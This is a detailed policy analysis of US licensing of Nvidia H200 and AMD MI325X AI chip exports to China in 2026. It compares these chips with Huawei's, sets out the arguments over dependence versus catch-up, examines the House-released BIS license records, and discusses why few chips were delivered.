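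New production favors the United States even more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of its estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at 4 percent, under what it calls very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production.

If three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output stays in the United States, American users will gain about 20 times as much computing power from Nvidia as Chinese users gain from Huawei. H200 exports at the cap would cut that ratio to about 10. Counting Google's and Amazon's own chips would raise both ratios. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, written before the rule, estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times without exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited H200 sales. The cap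 accounts for most of the difference between unlimited sales and sales under the rule.

### The H200, the H20 and Huawei's chips

H100-equivalents measure theoretical computing speed and ignore memory bandwidth, so they are a better guide to training models than to running them. The last column of the table below gives the theoretical maximum speed for running a model with 70 gigabytes of weights.

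| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4,800 | 69 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 1,000 | 1,600 | 23 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 1,000 | 4,000 | 57 |

An H200 is almost seven times as fast as an H20 for training, but only 20 percent faster when answering one user at a time. The speedup would be larger than that for a company serving many users at once.

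Huawei's Ascend 950DT is the closest Chinese rival to the H200, with about half its computing speed and five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 320,000 of them in 2026, mostly late in the year, but calls its breakdown by model uncertain. Huawei's more common chip, the 950PR, has a third of the H200's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic.

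Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates the 950PR more highly, between the H100 and the H200. The disagreement may come from comparing the chips' speeds at different numerical precisions. The 950PR can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, about as many as the H200 performs on 8-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware also mentions an estimate that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but adds that nobody can verify this because Nvidia's Hopper chips do not handle 4-bit numbers directly.

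Huawei's chips compare better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000, since Huawei has not published a price. If an H200 costs a Chinese buyer $27,000, then per dollar it provides nearly 50 percent more computing speed than the 950DT but about 10 percent less memory bandwidth. A buyer who mainly runs finished models could reasonably prefer the Chinese chip, if enough were available.

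Software widens the gap further, at least for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but, according to Epoch AI, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia system, but uses nearly four times as much power.

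## Do permitted sales keep China dependent on American chips or help it catch up?

In 2026, permitted sales probably did more to increase China's computing power than to keep it dependent on American chips, because Chinese chipmakers could not meet domestic demand. While that shortage lasts, H200 sales add to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales. The administration's argument that sales keep China dependent is stronger for software. China's leading developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and Beijing seems to worry that buying more would prolong that reliance.

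### The case for selling

In July 2025, when the administration decided to license the H20, White House AI adviser David Sacks was already arguing that the United States should keep its best and latest chips from China but take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). The H200 decision applied the same idea to a much better chip. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) described that decision as an effort to challenge Huawei in its home market with American competition.

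Officials also thought Huawei was catching up. According to a press report quoted in a letter from John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, they had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system. They also considered estimates that output of Huawei's Ascend 910C chip would rise to "a few million" in 2026. If Huawei could soon supply the whole Chinese market, refusing to sell would cost American companies a lot of money without denying China much.

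Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made the fullest case. In remarks prepared for House investigators on December 1, 2026, he said that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. He called this "the same mistake we made with 5G". In 2019, American officials feared that Huawei's mobile network equipment, which was good and cheap, would become the backbone of 5G networks around the world. Huang expects the same to happen with AI chips, as Chinese customers pay for Huawei's development until it can compete everywhere. He says in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* that Huawei is already exporting its technology.

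Sales also help fund American chipmakers' research. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security similarly said that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Finally, supporters point out that the H200 is no longer a leading chip, and that the rule withholds Nvidia's newer ones from China. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). On this view, China can buy enough to stay on American technology but not enough to overtake the United States.

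### The case against selling

In testimony to Congress the day after BIS issued the rule, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called it a myth that the United States could get China "addicted" to its chips (Pottinger, 2026, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*). He quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who had said days earlier that "the purpose of importing [technology] is to catch up better". According to Pottinger, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for the chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He thinks China will not abandon that investment just because Nvidia offers it an older chip.

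David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, disputes the claim that export controls cause China to develop its own chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) points out that China came to dominate or master solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. He told senators that reducing controls would "subsidize" China's development of its own technology rather than prevent it.

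Beijing evidently does not need an American embargo as a reason to protect an industry. Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026), an essay that otherwise criticizes the chip controls, describes how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments from the early 2000s, while its own network, UnionPay, was still much worse. Washington had not threatened to withhold payment cards from China, yet Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024.

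Sacks came close to conceding the point four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, when he said of China, "They're rejecting our chips." Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes him attributing this to China's wish for semiconductor independence.

Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticized the guidance on subsidiaries, argued for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that the H200 was out of date only by American standards. It was a generation behind in the United States but could still be the best chip in China, because Huawei's published plans included nothing better until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

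He estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028. But he wrote this before BIS published its volume cap, which probably allows 1 million or fewer.

Some conservatives who usually support the administration agree with the critics. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* asks, "why give your top adversary the exact thing it needs to catch up?" Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Both Amodei and Huang have a commercial interest in the issue, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia competes with Huawei.

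By July, Kessler was defending the sales partly by saying there had been "very few shipments". *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), published by FDD, the think tank where Pottinger runs the China program, replied that even limited sales were a serious risk. Kessler's defense also weakens his own side's argument that sales keep China's AI industry dependent, since so few chips are no more likely to do that than to help it catch up.

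### Are Chinese chipmakers short of customers or of chips?

The evidence from 2026 mostly shows that Huawei has buyers but can't make enough chips. A protected home market would help it a lot if it could make more chips but lacked buyers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in September Huawei brought forward its plans for new chips but admitted that supply could not keep up. In the same month, *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, reported that Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent as memory became more expensive. They couldn't easily have passed on such an increase if they had too few customers.

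The first of two main bottlenecks in China's AI chip production is the processor itself. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so the Chinese foundry SMIC has to use older equipment. McGuire argued that SMIC could not get beyond a 7-nanometer process, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. With larger transistors, each chip holds fewer of them and uses more power for the same work. SMIC's capacity is also limited, and Moolenaar's letter cites a report that Beijing was rationing it in late 2025 to put Huawei's orders first.

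The second bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could have produced up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked the memory for the rest. A year later, no Chinese company was making this memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was selling chips with what it called its own high-bandwidth memory, but had not said who made it.

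The White House's estimate of "a few million" Ascend 910Cs has proved too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei AI chips of all kinds in 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two scenarios of 1 million and 2 million. Moolenaar had warned that the 910C was a poor guide to what China could make on its own, because an outside analysis had found key parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in it. Huawei's CloudMatrix system matched Nvidia's only by linking far more chips.

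Huang's claim that China has "all the chips they need" is hard to reconcile with this or with what Chinese developers say. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, said in January that "the main bottleneck is production capacity". A writer who visited several leading Chinese AI companies in the spring reported the same impression in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*.

Data center spending is more ambiguous evidence. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones in 2025. McGuire attributes the low Chinese spending to a lack of chips, but weak revenue could be another reason. Brookings cites estimates that Chinese models cost on average a sixth as much per token as leading American ones, which leaves less money for data centers.

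Demand could still matter in the longer term, because a company that expects to sell every chip it makes has good reason to build more factories. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion piece, argues that the controls created Huawei's market, and cites Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC.

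Huawei is also looking for ways around its manufacturing limits. Its "LogicFolding" design stacks chips instead of shrinking their transistors, and the company says this will match TSMC's 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031. Huawei plans to release the training version of the Ascend 960 three quarters early, which would put a rival to the H200 on the market in early 2027, though the release date is little guide to how many Huawei can make.

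As of late 2026, Huawei's Ascend chips had waiting lists and rising prices. Unsold chips, falling prices or idle production lines at SMIC would be good evidence that Huawei had run short of customers.

### Do American sales take orders from Huawei?

Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million AI chips in a year and Chinese factories can make 1.5 million. If American companies sell them 800,000, Chinese chipmakers still sell all 1.5 million, and China ends up with 2.3 million chips instead of 1.5 million. American sales take customers from Huawei only after they pass 1.5 million.

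The dependence argument therefore conflicts with the volume cap. To deprive Huawei of revenue, the United States would have to sell China enough chips to end its shortage, but sales at that volume would also help Chinese AI most. BIS capped the volume for security reasons, which makes the policy unlikely to hurt Huawei much.

Real buyers are pickier than this example assumes. An H200 is much better than an Ascend for training, so even during a shortage, a company might cancel an Ascend order if it could get H200s. But another Chinese company would probably take the canceled chips. H200 sales could even help Huawei abroad. McGuire argued that China made too few chips to build large data centers both at home and overseas. If H200s met part of the demand at home, Huawei would have more chips for foreign customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip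 reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

There has been one brief test. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper data center products, including H200s, to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Huawei's forecast for the year works out at about $3 billion a quarter, so Nvidia's sales were serious competition. Yet during that quarter Chinese chipmakers were raising prices and Huawei was admitting it could not meet demand. The test is weak, because memory costs were pushing prices up anyway and Nvidia stopped the shipments in November. Several quarters of large H200 deliveries would be more informative, particularly if Huawei's and Cambricon's sales fell while their production capacity did not.

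Market share is a poor measure of whether China depends on American chips or is catching up, because Chinese companies can hold 90 percent of a market in which most customers are waiting for chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies are gaining share, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect domestic chips to reach that level.

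The revenue argument also depends on how many chips Nvidia can supply. Before the controls, the company earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200s for China brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue. Because factory capacity was scarce, making new chips for China would mostly have meant making fewer for other customers, so only H200s already in stock would have added revenue.

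### How long does software keep developers on Nvidia chips?

Even if the sales don't reduce Huawei's orders, they might keep Chinese programmers from working with its chips. Developers usually write AI models in a general framework, which passes each calculation to software tuned for a particular chip. For Nvidia chips, that software is CUDA, which the company has been building for almost two decades. A developer that switches to Huawei's chips has to replace or rewrite the tuned parts, check that the results still match, and find new ways to keep thousands of chips working together. Much of what its engineers have learned about why training runs fail also no longer applies.

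Most of the work of moving from Nvidia's CUDA software to an alternative only has to be done once. While Nvidia chips are available, no single company wants to do it, and each company that stays with CUDA gives the others less reason to leave. Once several large developers have switched, their tools and fixes make switching easier for everyone else. The administration wants to delay this shift, whereas critics think the Chinese government will force it whatever the US does.

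Chinese companies are well into the switch to domestic chips for running finished models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that they had begun to run strong models on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and to train some models on domestic chips. According to Brookings, DeepSeek optimized its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei wants its chips to be able to run every AI model.

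Training is harder to do on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI write that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Ascends. Bill Huizenga, a congressional subcommittee chairman, cited a Reuters report in February that the company had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026)). Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst, told Global Times that training is the harder problem because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. He expects China's existing H20s and H200s to sustain companies' current operations for another 6 to 12 months.

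The best support for the administration's theory comes from explanations of why Beijing rejects the chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, writes that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and give Chinese cloud companies less reason to adapt their software to local hardware. Sacks hoped for nearly the same effect. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also have reason to keep buying from Nvidia, since Huawei competes with them in cloud computing and would be an awkward supplier.

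McGuire instead thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was plausible in December 2025, when the US had just offered China the H200, but Beijing was still holding out months after that chip became available.

Dependence also requires a reliable supplier, and after Washington's reversals over the H20, Chinese companies had little reason to expect one. Nvidia's H200 shipments then stopped after only a few months. A Chinese developer that planned its next three years around the H200 would be taking a large risk. China's dependence would give the United States leverage mainly because it could cut off supply, but each cutoff or threat of one gives Chinese companies more reason to stop relying on American chips.

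Developers in China also use CUDA on smuggled chips and on chips they rent abroad, so some of the dependence that the administration hopes to preserve would exist even under a complete export ban.

The R2 failure suggests a test of whether the software lock-in is over. It would be over if a leading Chinese company trained a top model entirely on tens of thousands of domestic chips, then chose domestic chips again for its next model when it could have had H200s. Running a model on Ascends after training it on Nvidia chips is much weaker evidence.

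### How much does a lead in computing power matter?

The critics' case depends on computing power being decisive. If it isn't, withholding H200s achieves little, and selling them does little harm.

Chinese developers seem to think computing power matters a great deal. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's Lin Junyang gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within five years, and Pottinger says he gave the computing gap as the reason. Pottinger also quotes Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between China and the United States might be widening. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang was talking mainly about models, particularly the strong ones that American companies have not released, although he thought greater computing power helped to produce them.

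The models themselves are closer than the chips. Sacks put the American lead at one to two years in chips but only about six months in generative AI, according to Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal*. Some arithmetic shows how surprising this is. McGuire gives the growth in computing power for the largest training runs as 4.2 times a year. If a developer has 1/r of the leader's computing power and everything else is equal, it can match a given training run about

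ln(r) / ln(4.2) years

after the leader. A developer with half the leader's computing power would be about six months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 19 months behind. By one estimate, OpenAI alone has as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. A Chinese developer with a fifth of its country's total should therefore be more than a year behind, not six months.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, and Hugging Face suggests that scarcity pushed them to. They also rent chips abroad. Feith emphasizes distillation, in which a developer collects many answers from a rival's model and trains its own model on them. If distillation explains most of the difference, Chinese companies can follow American models closely but would find it much harder to pass them.

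H200 exports at the cap would add 30 to 50 percent to China's computing power. By the same formula, that increase is worth roughly two to three and a half months of progress at the rate the largest training runs are growing. The benefit could be much greater for a single developer that received a large share of the chips.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips to match the largest American training runs, not full parity, and that it probably had enough for runs on about 100,000 chips. But if current trends continue, a single leading model will require millions of chips by 2030. On that reasoning, a shortage that Chinese companies can work around today would become a serious obstacle later, and chips sold in the meantime would delay it.

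Brookings doubts that the lead matters much. It argues that China cares more about spreading good, cheap models through its economy than about having the best one, and that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States to power them. For a company automating its invoices, a model six months behind the best is probably fine. But spreading AI through an economy of China's size also takes a huge number of chips, because every answer a model gives uses computing power. And a lead of a few months can matter a lot in some fields. Brookings cites an analyst who considered the improvements between model generations marginal, but in the same month Feith pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyberattacks.

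The next two years should provide better evidence. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by late 2027. If Chinese models are still about six months behind American ones on new tests by then, a lead in computing power matters less than the critics believe, but if the gap has grown to 18 months, the lead matters a great deal. Researchers would have to allow for smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, all of which could keep Chinese models close however good Huawei's chips are.

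## Which licenses has the Commerce Department granted?

By May 11, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to companies in China, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that sellers had asked to export. Roughly two-thirds were Nvidia H200s and the rest were AMD chips. The figures come from a BIS summary of license applications, which Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on November 19. BIS has reportedly approved more buyers since May, but the number of chips covered is not public.

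### How the records became public

An export license application reveals a company's customers and sales plans, so the government normally keeps it secret. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) protects this information but makes an exception for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that the agency provides protected data when the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of a committee with jurisdiction requests it.

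A committee that has the data can publish it only after deciding that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on November 19 to release the documents, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee had previously disclosed licensing data about Chinese companies on the Entity List, in March 2023. It calls the 2026 release the most detailed in ECRA's history.

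Until then, the public had relied mostly on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in May that BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that the Commerce Department had provided a confidential list, presumably of approved buyers.

### Who may buy, and how many

The approvals cover 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest buyers by manufacturer. The "other buyers" row and the manufacturers' totals below are calculated from the published figures.

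| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed | 75,000 |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed | 4,000 |
| Other buyers | 307,868 | None listed | 307,868 |
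| All buyers | 579,868 | 300,000 | 879,868 |

The calculation assumes that AMD had no other approved buyers. That is probably right, because subtracting AMD's 300,000 chips from the total leaves 579,868 for Nvidia, and Cameron reported nearly 580,000 approved H200s. At 75,000 chips per buyer, the "other buyers" row must contain at least five companies. With the five named Nvidia customers, they would make ten, which fits Reuters' count. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* names the online retailer JD.com as one of the ten and reports that Lenovo and Foxconn received licenses as distributors.

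The AMD approvals for Tencent and ByteDance are in the names of wholly owned subsidiaries, Oriental Power Holdings and Beijing Zitiao Network Technology. Four of the buyers (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Seven of the nine known allowances are for exactly 75,000 chips, so that number looks like a standard ceiling rather than one based on each buyer's needs or risks. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, may buy as many AMD chips as ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers. Bloomberg had reported that officials were considering a 75,000-chip limit for each company's Nvidia and AMD chips combined. BIS evidently applied the limit to each manufacturer separately, since Tencent and ByteDance can each buy 150,000 chips.

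AMD's licenses are hard to reconcile with the rule's 50 percent volume cap. CNAS and IFP both expected only about 30,000 MI325Xs to go to China under the cap. Each of AMD's four allowances is more than twice that, and together they total 300,000. To export that many within the cap, AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 MI325Xs to American users.

The think tanks may have badly underestimated AMD's American sales. Some of the licensed chips could also be other AMD models, though J News Network describes the records as covering only the H200 and the MI325X. Or BIS may have read the rule leniently, either by pooling AMD's models when it calculated the allowance or by approving a maximum and leaving AMD to stay within the cap as it shipped. The H200 approvals, by contrast, are well below both think tanks' estimates of that chip's ceiling.

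### The other 2.6 million chips

By May 11, BIS had not approved the other 2,564,292 chips that companies had asked to sell. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, so BIS had refused some of them. It may still have been reviewing other requests, or may have approved them for smaller quantities. The number of chips in each group is unclear.

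On December 19, 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced the policy, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to the committee. At Nvidia's reported asking price of $27,000 per chip, the order would have been worth about $12 billion. It would have used more than half of the estimated allowance for all of China.

Nvidia filed that application almost four weeks before the January rule took effect. The presumption of denial still applied then, and BIS had not yet published the certifications it would require, so Nvidia presumably had to add them later. By May, BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, about a sixth of the number in the application.

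The 75,000 ceiling could explain most of the gap between requests and approvals. If Nvidia had filed six applications of that size and BIS had cut each to 75,000 chips, the cuts would account for 2.2 million of the unapproved chips without BIS rejecting any buyer. Some requests may also overlap, because a manufacturer and a distributor could each apply to supply the same customer. In that case, 3.4 million overstates how many chips Chinese companies wanted.

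BIS approved about one in four of the chips requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought this showed that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly", but it is weak evidence of careful review. Sellers can easily ask for more chips, and BIS could not have approved 3.4 million without breaking its own cap. The share of buyers it refused would be better evidence.

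Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny". According to the committee, the risk of diversion was rated "low" on every application from Nvidia and AMD, including those naming intermediaries that Mast suspects of being smuggling fronts. The uniform rating would be unsurprising if the sellers supplied it themselves, but it would not have helped officials tell risky buyers from safe ones.

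### Were any licenses approved before the rule took effect?

BIS almost certainly approved no H200 sales before January 15, when the old presumption of denial still applied, although the committee dates the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026. On February 24, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the committee that the department had not yet approved any H200 sale to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) covers the same testimony.

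The December date therefore most likely refers to the first applications, such as Nvidia's for Tencent. BIS must also have approved all 579,868 H200s in the eleven weeks between the hearing and May 11.

Peters was answering a question about the H200, so his testimony doesn't rule out an earlier approval for AMD. Such an approval would have been odd, though, because Trump had promised AMD the same treatment as Nvidia, and officials had little reason to approve AMD's chips under the stricter policy they were about to replace.

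### Conditions on the licenses

On February 4, well before the hearing, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* that the government had said about two weeks earlier that it would license H200s for ByteDance. The sale was held up because Nvidia had not accepted the proposed conditions on how the chips could be used, including the Know Your Customer (KYC) requirement as officials had drafted it. That requirement was meant to keep China's military from getting access to the chips. Freifeld's source said Nvidia was also negotiating the terms of licenses for other Chinese companies.

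Nvidia had reason to be cautious, because a seller that accepts a strict KYC condition becomes responsible for checks its customer carries out in China, and could lose the license or face penalties if those checks fail. Nvidia and officials must have reached an agreement by May 11, because ByteDance is among the approved buyers. It is not public whether Nvidia gave way or officials softened the wording.

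The final conditions could considerably affect how strict the policy is. BIS could have used them to fill gaps in the January rule, for example by setting a minimum standard for KYC procedures or requiring regular updates to the list of remote users. Nvidia told CNBC that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", but the limit of 75,000 is the only specific term that is widely known.

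### What "Approved, not shipped" means

The BIS tables mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", meaning that as of May 11, BIS had authorized the exports but had no record of them taking place. Reuters reported the same month that no deliveries had occurred.

The label does not show whether the chips later left the United States. BIS licenses are usually valid for four years. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun, but that there had been "very few". EconoTimes points out that the records also do not show whether sellers later shipped approved chips under amended licenses or through other jurisdictions.

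A license permits exports up to a certain quantity, but the buyer may not have placed an order and may purchase fewer chips or none. Some people reacted to the records as if the approved chips had been delivered. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, quotes former official Chris McGuire calling it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China went to companies on the Pentagon's list. Those companies were approved for 31 percent of the chips (272,000 of 879,868), but their share of the chips delivered is unknown.

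### Licenses granted after May

In mid-July, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies were among the latest to receive US approval to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. Reuters did not establish when BIS approved the three companies, so some of their chips could already be in the May total. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described a growing group of licensed buyers.

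BIS may also have raised the ceiling for some buyers by August, when *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the allowances at up to 100,000 chips per company. That figure matches neither the 75,000 H200s that the May records list for Tencent and ByteDance nor their combined 150,000 from both manufacturers, but it may be imprecise.

Nvidia's account also suggests that BIS continued to approve licenses into the summer. The company said in November that review and licensing had taken "more than half a year", but the BIS summary is dated only about five months after Nvidia's December application for Tencent.

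### Reported pressure on staff

On the day Mast released the records, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in the preceding months to speed up approvals of H200 sales. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). It is unclear which departments objected, and to which sales.

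The Commerce Department defended its licensing in more general terms when reporters asked about the House records. It said its approach followed the January rule, which required applicants to meet significant additional security requirements to get case-by-case review. The BIS spokesperson told CNBC that decisions involved "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies".

That doesn't contradict The Information's account, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can consult a department and then overrule it. In the January rule, BIS wrote that it would judge each application together with "reviewing agencies". Under the Export Administration Regulations, a department that disagrees with BIS can take the dispute to committees that Commerce officials chair, and eventually to the president. Approving a sale over an objection is therefore not necessarily improper. It would be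 more serious if Kessler's instructions had kept a department from appealing.

Another sign of friction that week was an unusual statement from BIS about its new rule on remote access to chips. According to Inquisitr, BIS said that officials at Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

The House records can't show whether Kessler rushed the approvals, because they end on May 11 and a November report about "recent months" more likely concerns licenses that BIS considered in the summer and fall.

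## Why have so few of the approved chips reached China?

Few of the approved chips have reached China, mainly because Beijing has let companies import only small numbers of them. By early November 2026, probably 30,000 to 60,000 Nvidia H200s had arrived on the mainland, or 5 to 10 percent of the nearly 580,000 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved by May. Slow licensing in Washington also delayed sales in the first months of the year. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips.

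### January to May: approvals without deliveries

White House AI adviser David Sacks said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, repeated the remark when BIS posted its rule on January 13. News from China that month supported his claim. *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* reported that customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, although Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of them. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200* reported that other officials had told technology companies to buy the chips only when necessary.

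Within about two weeks, Beijing appeared to relent. On January 28, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were waiting for permission. But officials were still working out the conditions. One of Reuters' sources said these were too restrictive and that approved customers were not yet placing orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*.

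Nvidia couldn't have filled those orders anyway, because BIS had not approved any H200 sales to China as of February 24. When BIS later issued licenses, it allowed the three companies 75,000 Nvidia chips each, or 225,000 in total. That is little more than half the number Beijing had reportedly approved in January. If the Chinese approvals had stood, Washington's limit would have been the tighter one for these buyers.

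By May, about ten companies had American licenses, but Nvidia had delivered no chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing, which he said was trying to keep companies' investment "focused on their own domestic industry". It is unclear what happened to the January approvals, but by summer officials were discussing a much smaller number.

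### July to November: the first deliveries

In early July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of H200s. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin makes clear that this included Hong Kong. Kessler had a reason to play down the shipments, since he was defending the licenses to skeptical lawmakers. But misstating the numbers would have been a considerable risk, because his department had given Congress a confidential list of the applications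 and their status.

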